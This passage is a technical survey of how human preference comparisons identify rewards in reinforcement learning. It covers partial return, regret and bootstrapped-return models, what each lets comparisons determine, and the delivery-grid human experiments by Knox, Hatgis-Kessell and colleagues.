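In the tunnel experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, both trajectories in each pair started in the same state, so the experiment could not have shown whether people take that state's value into account. Knox and colleagues fitted a model to their delivery data that gives the first state's value its own weight. For the same reason, estimating that weight requires pairs with different starting states.

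Comparisons that can't separate partial return from regret can still be good for training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* asks for comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short segments, to reduce the harm from a wrong preference model. If the trajectories start in the same state of a deterministic task and run to the end of the episode, partial return and regret make the same predictions, so the comparisons can't show which one people follow.

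Random sampling has a milder version of the problem, because the models may agree on many of the sampled pairs. For the first stage of their human study, Knox and colleagues listed every three-step segment in the delivery grid and formed almost 30 million pairs. They chose many of their questions from the pairs for which partial return and regret favour different segments.

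## What each assumption lets comparisons identify

Even if a researcher knows which score labelers use and can collect unlimited comparisons, more than one reward may fit the answers. More data of the same kind can't distinguish two rewards that give the same probabilities for every comparison. How much this matters depends on how far the two rewards can differ and on what the agent will do with them. The results below assume that the learning program uses the same preference model as the labelers, and a program that uses the wrong model has further problems.

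Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if every reward that fits unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments has the same optimal policies as the true reward, even if the rewards themselves differ. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) list the changes to a reward that leave the comparison results unchanged, then ask whether those changes matter for a given use, including in a different environment.

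### Partial return without errors

Suppose labelers always choose the segment with the larger partial return and choose at random when the partial returns are equal. Their answers reveal how segments rank by partial return, but not how much their partial returns differ.

Knox and colleagues prove that this can leave the best action undetermined. Their example is the gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. On average, it beats a safe 0 if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, labelers prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, so their comparisons don't determine which prize is correct or whether the agent should gamble.

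This failure depends on the agent gambling only once. If it could play twice, labelers could compare a trajectory with one win and one loss to one that plays safe both times. The win and loss total 1 when the prize is 11 and −1 when it is 9, so the preference would reverse between the two prizes.

Error-free answers can also fail to identify the best route in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step. The detour is better because its rewards total −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. Labelers who compare single steps give the same answers in both cases, because each detour step has a higher reward than the direct exit. Two-step segments can contain the whole detour, so comparing them would distinguish the two cases.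 But Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar environment for any fixed segment length by making the detour one step longer than the segments.

Allowing segments of different lengths helps identify the reward in some environments. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state, where one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. Labelers are indifferent between taking the first action twice and the second once, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards. In other environments, error-free answers are consistent with any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero rewards at zero.

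### What errors add

If labelers make errors that follow the logistic formula, their answers contain more information. Suppose they compare a single step with an empty segment, in which the agent does nothing and earns nothing. If they choose the step with probability $p$, then

$$r(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the corridor, with a rationality coefficient β of 1, labelers choose the step 27% of the time. The logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, which is the step's true reward. Skalse and colleagues use this comparison to prove that unlimited answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If β is unknown, the answers determine the rewards only up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

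In practice, the information in the error rate can be very hard to extract. In the gamble, labelers would prefer playing safe to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, labelers would choose the win 75% of the time with a prize of 1.1 and 71% of the time with a prize of 0.9. A few thousand answers could reveal that difference.

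Labelers can also reveal the size of a gap without making errors if they compare gambles before the outcomes are known. They would choose the gamble over the safe action if the prize were 11, but not if it were 9. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices between probability distributions over whole trajectories always determine the optimal policies. But labelers would have to judge a distribution of possible outcomes instead of watching two clips.

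### An unknown constant

The comparison with an empty segment is important because most datasets contain only pairs of segments of equal length. In those pairs, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels, whether or not the comparisons contain errors.

In the corridor, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to +1. Labelers who judge by partial return would still answer every comparison between two-step segments the same way, as long as neither segment stops early at the goal. But an agent that earns +1 per step should never reach the goal, because reaching it ends the episode.

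The constant is harmless if all episodes from a given state have the same length, since it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, partial return performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they corrected for the problem.

An early finish can determine the constant if the program counts any later reward as zero. Suppose one agent steps from cell 3 to the goal and stops, while another takes two steps elsewhere in the corridor. If the reward is −1 per step, the totals are −1 and −2, and labelers prefer the early finish 73% of the time. If it is +1, the totals are 1 and 2, and they prefer the early finish 27% of the time.

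A fixed segment length can also leave other offsets undetermined, such as an extra amount for every step out of an odd-numbered cell when all segments have two steps. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of minimum and maximum lengths to future work.

### An unknown discount factor

Under partial return, comparisons of single steps also can't identify the discount factor, because it only affects rewards from the second step onwards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 and finish, or take 0 now and 3 at the next step. Waiting is worth 2.7 if γ = 0.9 and 1.5 if γ = 0.5, so it is the better choice only in the first case. Single-step comparisons can identify the three rewards, but not whether the agent should wait.

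Two-step segments would solve the problem in this example. Labelers who discount within the segment would prefer waiting 67% of the time with γ = 0.9 and 38% with γ = 0.5. Labelers who judge by regret would prefer waiting at the same rates after seeing only the first step, because the value of waiting already includes the discounted reward of 3.

Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models uses single-step segments. If that step is a complete response that ends the episode, there are no later rewards to discount, so the missing information matters only in longer tasks. Skalse and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the program is given the discount factor.

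### Comparing whole episodes

Suppose instead that labelers only compare whole episodes from the same starting state. Their answers no longer determine the reward for each step, even with logistic errors. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero in terminal states, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for both episodes, so the difference between their returns is unaffected.

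In the corridor, using $V^*$ as the potential changes the reward from −1 per step to 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left. The return for walking straight from cell 1 to the goal rises from −3 to 0, and the return for stepping back to cell 0 first rises from −5 to −2, so the direct route's return is 2 higher under either reward.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The ambiguity is therefore harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where labelers judged it.

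### Why regret identifies the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable for any fixed segment length, with or without errors and even if the discount factor is unknown. The proof has four steps:

1. A reward that fits unlimited answers as well as possible must predict the same choice probabilities as the true reward.
2. The two rewards therefore rank all segments in the same order, because labelers choose the segment with less regret more than half the time.
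3. The segments at the top of this ranking have zero regret, so every action in them is optimal.
4. Every optimal action appears in one of these segments, so the ranking determines the optimal actions in every state.

The proof relies on regret having the same minimum from every starting state. Partial return has no equivalent value that marks optimal segments, because the segment with the highest total reward may contain a bad decision with a lucky outcome, and the best segment available from a poor starting state may have a low total.

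In the gamble, regret ranks both outcomes above playing safe if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9, so comparisons can distinguish the two prizes. Knox and colleagues note that change in expected return, like partial return, gives the same ranking for either prize when comparisons contain no errors: the win first, the safe action second and the loss last.

If adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the best action, it also changes which segments have zero regret, so the difference shows up in comparisons based on regret.

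With logistic errors, unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies and also every optimal advantage, up to scale if β is unknown. To find an action's advantage, the program can compare a segment containing only optimal actions with one that starts with that action and is optimal afterwards. Their scores differ by the size of the advantage.

### A second exit

The optimal advantages still don't determine the reward. For any function $V$ of the state that is zero in terminal states, consider the reward

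$$r'(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Suppose the future after each action is worth $V(s')$. Then taking action $a$ in state $s$ is worth $A^*(s,a) + V(s)$ in total. The best action has an advantage of 0, so the best total is $V(s)$, which makes $V$ the optimal value function for the new reward. Any other action falls short of $V(s)$ by the same amount as under the true reward, so every segment has the same regret as before.

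In the corridor, very different rewards can therefore produce identical answers. Suppose someone opens a second exit, so that entering cell 0 also ends the episode, but the step rewards stay the same. The last two columns of the table give the return for walking from cell 1 to each exit.

| Choice of $V$ | Reward for a step right | Reward for a step left | Left to the new exit | Right to the old goal |
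|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values: −4, −3, −2, −1 in cells 0 to 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 0 in every cell | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 in cells 0 to 3 | 0, or 10 for entering the goal | −2 | −2 | 10 |

The agent should leave through the new exit, one step away, if it has the true reward, but walk three steps to the old goal if it has either of the others. Before the new exit opened, a labeler who judged by regret would have given the same answers under all three rewards, so the program could not have identified the correct one from those comparisons.

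The reward of −2 for a step to the left includes the penalty for coming back. The agent had to come back in the original corridor, but it doesn't if it can leave at cell 0. Shaping with a potential is harmless only if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and here it is −4 at cell 0. Comparisons of whole episodes under partial return have the same weakness.

Collecting comparisons on both maps would help. With the second exit open, a labeler with the true reward counts a step from cell 1 to cell 2 as a mistake with a regret of 2, so a program that had learned 0 and −2 would have to revise its reward. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity. Here, the reward in cells 1 to 3 could still vary somewhat, but not in a way that affects the best action on either map.

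### When an action's odds change

When an action's outcome is random, regret comparisons also can't identify the reward for each outcome. Regret depends on the action's average reward, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another doesn't change any answer if the average stays the same.

The tunnel from cell 1 comes out in cell 3 or cell 0 with equal probability, and the true reward is −1 either way. A reward of 9 for coming out in cell 3 and −11 for cell 0 has the same average, so regret-based answers can't rule it out. If the agent learns this reward and the tunnel later leads to cell 3 three times out of four, the average learned reward rises to 4, while the average true reward is still −1. The agent might then keep going back to use the tunnel.

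Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every action whose odds have changed, we can pick any average reward in the new environment, and some reward function that fits the old answers will produce it. The result applies to any method that learns only from action values or quantities computed from them, including optimal advantages.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action removes this ambiguity. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed penalty per step, but wrong for a lottery ticket that pays only when it wins. Partial return avoids the ambiguity when labelers compare short segments, because they see which outcome occurred and judge its reward. Change in expected return avoids it for the same reason, although the potential remains undetermined.

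### If labelers expect a weaker agent

Answers that follow the belief-based score can still identify the optimal policies, even though the labeler expects the agent to follow another policy, $\pi_b$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that using the advantages under any fixed policy as the reward shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

If a labeler expects the agent in the corridor to step left or right at random, walking straight from cell 1 to the goal scores 12, and stepping back to cell 0 first scores 10. The direct route scores 2 more, as it does under the true reward.

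If all segments have the same length, the program must still determine the unknown constant. It can do so if given $\pi_b$, because the average advantage under that policy is zero in every state. The remaining ambiguity is the same as for regret, so a second exit could still mislead the agent.

The result also requires the labeler to understand how the environment works. If the labeler misunderstands it, the advantages are those of the environment the labeler imagines, and the recovered policies are optimal in that imagined environment.

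### Bootstrapped return and the Alignment Theorem

The Alignment Theorem of Marklund and Van Roy gives conditions under which comparisons based on bootstrapped return determine the reward $r$, even if the labeler's estimate $V$ of what follows the segment is wrong.

The theorem concerns people's preferences between futures that never end, or more precisely between lotteries over such futures. A reward expresses these preferences if people favour the lottery with the higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, they favour the one that accumulates more reward relative to that average. The theorem has two axioms:

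- **Reward representation.** Some reward function of the state and action expresses the labeler's preferences between lotteries.
- **Alignment.** The labeler has a policy and a set of transition probabilities in mind. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with the first segment and continues in this imagined way to the lottery that starts with the second.

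The imagined continuation can be completely wrong, as long as the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on the segment.

If both axioms hold, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all the labeler's preferences between segments, and in every such pair $r$ also represents the labeler's preferences between lotteries. A program that fits the comparisons perfectly can therefore train an agent on its $r$ and discard its $V$.

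The proof first subtracts the long-run average reward from the reward for each step. The result splits into a sum over the segment and a value $V$ that depends only on the last state, which gives the bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy then show that the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor and a constant. For example, if the worst state-action pair has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1, then repeating a third pair worth 0.3 1,000 times gives the same total as 300 repetitions of the best pair and 700 of the worst. If both sequences end in the same state, $V$ cancels, so we can read the third pair's reward from the mixture at which the labeler becomes indifferent.

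This argument doesn't require logistic errors, only that labelers choose their preferred segment more than half the time. A long sequence replaces a gamble, much as playing twice reveals whether the prize is 11 or 9. The unknown constant is harmless because the futures never end. A task that finishes is treated as one in which the agent stays at the goal forever, so the constant applies to those steps too.

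The theorem has limited practical use because its segments can be any sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones. In the corridor, for example, a labeler might have to judge a segment in which the agent steps right from cell 1 a thousand times in a row.

With only real segments, the comparisons may not separate $r$ from $V$. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 has a bootstrapped return of −3 if the labeler's values are correct. This could come from a reward of −1 and a value of −2, or from a reward of −3 and a value of 0. If all segments have a single step and transitions are deterministic, no comparison can distinguish the two explanations. Segments of different lengths, including empty ones, would distinguish them.

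The alignment axiom also seems to exclude labelers who judge by partial return, because their $V$ is zero everywhere, while later rewards usually aren't. Marklund and Van Roy extend the theorem to these labelers by adding a fictitious state with no reward and letting the labeler imagine that the agent goes there after the segment.

### Two labelers on a five-by-five grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea in a simulation. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid should go to the top right corner and stay there, so the reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Two simulated labelers share this goal. One believes the walls are solid. The other believes the grid wraps around, so this labeler assigns a high value to all four corners.

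Each labeler compared random walks of length 3. The researchers removed pairs that ended in the same state to make the problem harder. The program fitted a separate reward and value for every state, and recovered the shared reward from either labeler's answers. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

That is a lot of data for a 25-cell grid, and about eight times what people provided in the delivery task. The simulated labelers also followed the bootstrapped return formula exactly, which people may not do.

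Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied one labeler's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in $V$ then influenced the answers more. It became faster, especially with the larger values, when all segments ended in the same state, so that the labeler's estimate of that state's value cancelled out. A researcher worried about mistaken beliefs can therefore compare segments that end in the same state, although these comparisons can't be used to learn what the beliefs are.

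### The cost of adding the first state

A reward learned from bootstrapped return can still be valid after the map changes. If the program recovers −1 per step in the corridor, the agent will correctly use the second exit. The fitted $V$ won't still be valid, because it describes what the labeler expected on the old map.

This advantage depends on the score having no term for the first state. Potential shaping adds $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the undiscounted sum of rewards in a segment. The program can cancel $\Phi(s_n)$ by subtracting $\Phi$ from $V$, but nothing in the model can cancel $-\Phi(s_0)$. Comparisons between segments with different starting states therefore rule out the shaped rewards.

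The extension that Marklund and Van Roy suggest, a free function $W$ of the first state, can absorb the missing part, so the model loses the ability to rule out shaping. In the corridor, both of these combinations give every segment a score equal to its negated regret:

| Reward | $V$ for the last state | $W$ for the first state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | $V^*$ | $-V^*$ |
| 0 for right, −2 for left | 0 | 0 |

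The more general model would fit more kinds of labelers, but it would have the same problem as regret when the second exit opens. A researcher can avoid this problem only by restricting $W$. For example, if the program fixed $W$ at $-\tfrac{1}{2}V$ to match the half weight that people gave the first state in the delivery task, the shaping terms would no longer cancel, and the comparisons could again rule out shaped rewards.

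### History-dependent reward: a score for every segment

The most flexible history-dependent model gives every segment its own score, $R(\sigma)$. Unlimited comparisons then determine the scores of all segments labelers have seen, up to a constant, but provide no information about any other segment.

In the hallway with the door and the alarm, the agent has three actions, so there are 59,049 different ten-step segments, and the model needs a number for each. Even if labelers compared all of them many times, their answers would not constrain the numbers for eleven-step segments. A Markov reward on the same recorded state has only three numbers, one for each action, or six if the state also records whether the alarm is on. These numbers determine the total for a segment of any length.

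The same problem appears in very short segments. Suppose labelers always prefer that the agent switch off the alarm before opening the door rather than after. A person would expect this preference to stay the same if each sequence began with a one-step wait. The model with separate scores allows the preference to reverse, because it has no rule connecting the longer segments to the shorter ones.

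Theoretical work on trajectory-level rewards assumes such a rule. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let the reward depend on a whole trajectory in a non-Markov way, and note that comparisons can identify it only up to an additive constant. The "regret" in their title is the performance an algorithm loses while it learns, not a way of judging segments. Their guarantees require the reward to belong to a class of limited complexity. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of known trajectory features, so the program has to learn one weight per feature instead of one score per trajectory. A reward model with a small memory imposes a different structure.

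### Reward or expectation?

With a free score, we also can't distinguish what labelers value in a segment from what they expect to happen afterwards. Suppose a labeler has the ordinary reward of −1 per step in the corridor and judges segments by bootstrapped return with correct values. Segment A, the walk from cell 1 to cell 3, scores −3, and segment B, the walk back, scores −5. A history-dependent reward could produce the same scores as totals earned within the segments, with nothing expected afterwards.

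To train an agent, the program has to turn these scores into rewards for single steps. It could set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes the score of the segment so far:

$$\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t} r_k + V(s_{t+1})\Big] - \Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} r_k + V(s_t)\Big] = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the corridor, this gives 0 for a step to the right and −2 for a step to the left. The labeler's expectations about the old map are now part of the reward, and the agent will ignore the second exit, even though it would have gone there under the labeler's true reward.

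Comparing whole episodes removes this confusion, because no reward can follow the end of an episode. Shi and colleagues use such comparisons, with every episode starting in the same state and lasting the same number of steps. But there are more possible trajectories when trajectories are longer, so the program depends even more on its assumptions about how their scores are related.

If a researcher knows what the memory should contain and adds it to the state, the results for partial return apply. If the memory is unknown, the program has to infer both the memory and the reward. Skalse and colleagues don't extend their analysis to history-dependent rewards, but they expect new ambiguities, including history-dependent versions of potential shaping.

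The table lists what unlimited comparisons determine under each assumption. A change of environment means a new map, new transition probabilities or a new way for an episode to end. No method learns the reward for transitions that were impossible in the original environment.

| Assumption | What comparisons recover | What stays undetermined | Does it survive a change of environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
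| Partial return without errors | The order of segment totals | The relative sizes of rewards, in some environments | Not reliably, and the best action may be unclear even in the original environment |
| Partial return with logistic errors, single steps | Differences in reward between steps | A constant per step, and the discount factor | Yes, if other information fixes the constant and the discount factor |
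| Partial return with logistic errors, whole episodes from one start | The optimal policies | Potential shaping | Not in general |
| Regret | The optimal policies, and every optimal advantage if errors are logistic | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Not in general |
| Bootstrapped return, under the two axioms | The reward, up to scale and a constant | The scale and the constant | The reward does, but the labeler's value estimates don't |
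| Bootstrapped return with a free term for the first state | The optimal policies, if other information fixes the constant | Potential shaping | Not in general |
| History-dependent reward with a free score per segment | The scores of the segments compared, up to a constant | The scores of all other segments, and the division between reward and expected value | No |

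## Do people judge by regret? The delivery-task experiment

Comparisons based on regret would identify the optimal policies, but people may not compare segments that way. Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on human answers in the 2022 paper that introduced it. They published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 and released the dataset, code and labeling interface.

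### Fifty people and a delivery van

Participants judged short drives by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and transitions are deterministic. An episode ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep | −50 |
| Driving onto white road | −1 |
| Driving onto brick | −2 |
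| A coin in the cell | +1 extra |
| A roadblock in the cell | −1 extra |

A van that drives into a house or the edge of the map stays where it is and still pays for the road surface. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, so the van's location is the whole state and the reward is Markov. If the coins disappeared, the reward for entering a cell would depend on whether the van had been there before.

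Participants read instructions that gave these rewards in dollars and defined the goal as the best financial result for the van. They then drove the van themselves, first on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then twice on the map used in the study. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. The task is therefore a fairly demanding test of the regret model, which assumes that labelers recognise optimal behaviour. A cell's approximate value is easier to judge, because it depends mostly on the cell's distance from the destination.

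Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They could choose either segment, answer "same" or answer "can't tell", and the researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

The researchers collected data from 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules and 35 more who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

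The filtering removed 65% of participants, so the results describe people who understood the task well. The rule about sheep probably didn't favour either model, since both strongly predict that people will avoid a collision. It is less clear whether the test of the rules favoured one. Two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick could ever be a good choice. The correct answer is yes, because a shorter route can outweigh the penalty, and people who see this may also be more inclined to think about where a drive leads.

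### Pairs that set the models against each other

Suppose two vans start from the same cell, worth $40, and every cell nearby is white road. The first drives three cells towards the destination. This costs $3 and ends in a cell worth $43, so the regret is $0. The second drives three cells away from the destination and collects a coin in the last one. This costs $2 after counting the coin and ends in a cell worth $37, so the regret is $5. The second van is better by $1 on partial return but worse by $5 on regret.

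Knox and colleagues chose many pairs of this kind, so the difference between the models may be larger or smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

This first stage supplied 1,437 of the answers. When the researchers fitted a reward to them with partial return, the resulting agent did worse than one that moved at random, so they collected a second batch solely to help partial return. In some of the new pairs, only one drive ended the episode, and in others the two drives ended at different times. The second stage must have supplied the remaining 375 answers, although the paper reports 311.

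### Equal differences in partial return

Partial return predicts the same split of answers for every pair in which the first drive earned exactly $1 less than the second, whatever curve turns score differences into probabilities. Regret predicts that, among these pairs, people will choose the first drive more often the more its van improved its position compared with the other van.

Knox and colleagues tested this on pairs whose partial returns differed by $1 or $2, the only groups with enough informative pairs. In both groups, the improvement in state value had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with people's preferences (p < 0.0001). That is a moderate correlation, but single answers are noisy and can take only three values, so even a correct model's correlation would be well below 1.

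The p-value is probably too small, because the usual test treats all answers as independent and each person gave about 36 of them. The result also assumes that people used the dollar amounts they had learned. Someone who cared more about roadblocks than those amounts implied, for example, would arrive at different totals. But the result doesn't depend on the logistic formula, so it is stronger evidence against partial return than a comparison of losses alone.

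### How well each model predicts the answers

Knox and colleagues also computed each model's cross-entropy loss. They kept the reward at its taught value and fitted only a scale factor. They fitted it on nine tenths of the answers, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to a person's answer.

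| Model | Loss per answer | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Logistic-linear | 0.548 | 58% |

The seemingly small difference between partial return and regret adds up over 1,812 answers. If the answers were independent, they would be more than $10^{35}$ times as likely under regret as under partial return.

No model predicts individual answers well, though. Some loss is unavoidable because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models. The researchers also added a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, and fitted the rate to the data. This left the losses unchanged to three decimal places.

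### Half weight for the first state

The logistic-linear model gives each part of the regret formula its own weight:

$$f(\sigma) = w_1 V^*(s_0) + w_2 \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + w_3 V^*(s_n)$$

Partial return and regret are both special cases of this model, so it can always fit its training data at least as well as either. It also predicted held-out answers better, so the improvement doesn't come from overfitting. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. Dividing them by the largest makes them easier to compare with the other models.

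| Model | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negated regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the money earned during the drive, which is what regret predicts. But they gave the value of the first state about half the weight that regret does. Their judgments therefore fall roughly midway between regret and Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, which ignores the first state.

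For example, suppose two vans each drive three steps straight towards the destination on white road. One starts 6 steps away, in a cell worth $45, and the other starts 16 steps away, in a cell worth $35. Both have a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0, so both models predict an even split. With the fitted weights, the van that starts closer scores (0.32 − 0.18) × 10 = 1.4 higher, so people should choose it 80% of the time. People seem to give a van some credit for starting closer to the destination.

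These weights describe all participants together. Everyone may give the first state half weight, or some people may judge by regret while others ignore the first state. Fitting the weights separately for each person could help distinguish these possibilities, although each person gave only 36 answers.

### Learning a reward from the answers

A model that predicts answers better should also help a program learn a better reward. To test this, Knox and colleagues split the answers into training sets of different sizes and fitted a reward with six features to each set. They trained an agent on each learned reward and scored it under the true reward, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an optimal agent gets 1. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

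Fitting a reward under the regret model is harder than under partial return, because every change to the guessed reward also changes the state values. The researchers approximated these values as follows:

1. They generated random reward functions and found an optimal policy for each, which gave 70 different ones.
2. For each policy and each starting state, they calculated how much of each feature the agent would collect on average, such as the number of coins.
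3. For any guessed reward, they could then work out each policy's return as a weighted sum of these amounts, and they used approximately the best return as the state's value.

They removed any policy that was also optimal under the true reward, so the program could not simply pick out the right answer.

| Answers per training set | Number of sets | Near-optimal agents | p-value for the difference in return |
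|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Both models | – |
| 906 | 2 | Both models | – |
| About 362 | 5 | Both models, every time | 0.043 |
| About 181 | 10 | Both models, every time | 0.028 |
| About 91 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| About 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
| About 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |

With a few hundred answers, the choice of model made little practical difference. Regret usually gave a slightly higher return, but both agents were already close to optimal. The p-value reported for five sets is too low, because an exact two-sided test can't give a value below 0.0625 with so few. The reported value must come from an approximation.

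When the researchers used only the first-stage answers, the agent trained with regret scored 0.999 and the one trained with partial return scored −12.7. The scores were the same when they left out only the pairs in which a drive ended early, because partial return needs such pairs to determine the unknown constant in the reward for each step. This shows a weakness of partial return as a learning method, but it provides little evidence about how people judge.

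The same caution applies to the smaller training sets. In a simulation with 100 random grids, each model learned from 100 answers that followed it exactly. Regret led to near-optimal agents in 90 grids and partial return in 80. Regret therefore has an advantage even when both models fit their answers perfectly, which may explain some of its advantage with human answers.

Knox and colleagues also tested the rewards learned from human answers on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The regret and partial return models did about equally well for four of the seven training-set sizes. Regret did better for the other three, and for two of these, partial return failed to produce a near-optimal agent about twice as often. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2), and the researchers say they can't conclude that regret is better here.

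### What the result means for history dependence

The reward in this experiment was Markov, and participants had passed a test of its rules. Partial return still fitted their answers worse than regret did, so a poor fit by partial return is not enough to show that a reward depends on history.

The experiment can't rule out history dependence, because it didn't include a history-dependent model. People may have had preferences that nobody taught them, such as a dislike of vans that double back. Suppose a van on white road drives one cell towards the destination, goes back, and drives forward again. Its partial return is −3 and its regret is 2. A labeler who added up rewards and subtracted $1 for each return to an earlier cell would also score this van $2 lower than one that drove straight ahead for three cells.

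Other drives can distinguish these two explanations. A drive that moves away from the destination for three steps on white road visits no cell twice but has a regret of 6. The dataset is public, so researchers could check whether people dislike such drives as much as the regret model predicts. They could also fit a model with memory and compare its loss with 0.573 for the regret model and 0.548 for the logistic-linear model.

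The study also can't show whether people judged the van's trajectories by regret or by change in expected return, because the two are equal in this deterministic task.

The losses also show only how people use a reward they know. The researchers held the taught reward fixed, but a more flexible partial-return model, of the kind Knox and colleagues analysed in 2023, might fit the same answers well by learning optimal advantages.

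### Later control groups and other tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose team shares members with the original one, ran the closest thing to a replication. They mainly studied how to influence people's answers, but they didn't try to influence their control groups. The table shows how often each model's preferred segment matched a person's answer.

| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
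|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid, training experiment | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery grid, question experiment | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Grid with a spaceship and different rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret did better than partial return by 13 to 15 percentage points in all three groups. Most of the segments came from random actions, so the result doesn't depend on choosing pairs where the models disagree. Partial return probably lost some accuracy to ties, since many random segments had the same partial return. The groups were small, and the researchers again excluded many people, including 9 of 19 in the first group and 11 of 20 in the second.

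Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe another control group that seems to consist largely of participants from the original 2022 study. It had 42 people in the first stage and 8 in the second, which also had 375 pairs. During practice, this group saw the van's "opportunity cost", which is its regret. If the 2022 participants saw this too, practice may have encouraged them to think in terms of regret. The groups in the table saw only the van's score so far, which is its partial return, and regret still predicted their answers better.

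The half weight for the first state has no such support, because both segments in each of these later pairs started in the same cell.

In the same team's experiment with random tunnels, regret matched 65.9% of the control group's answers and change in expected return matched 67.8%. These rates are too close to show which measure people follow.

There is little evidence from other kinds of task. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared animations of a robot with each segment's total reward displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. An indirect movement may have high regret, but people may also dislike clumsiness for its own sake, in which case the task's reward leaves out something they care about. The study didn't test regret, so we can't tell from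 it which explanation is right.

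## How questions, training and beliefs about the agent change the answers

In the delivery task, regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. But the rule people use may depend on how the question is worded, what they have practised, or how competent the agent seems. Researchers have tested all three by giving different groups the same kind of comparison under different conditions.

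### Five attempts to change the rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five such experiments, in a paper released in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They wanted to get labelers to follow the preference model that a program assumes, which may be easier than finding a better model. Participants first learned the rewards of the task, so the researchers knew which segment each model ranked higher. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group whose answers they tried to move towards a target model.

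The percentages in the table are the shares of answers that matched the target model's preferred segment. The p-values come from a separate comparison of the probabilities the target model assigned to each group's answers.

| What changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown with each segment | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | < 0.01 |
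| Number shown with each segment | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | > 0.05 |
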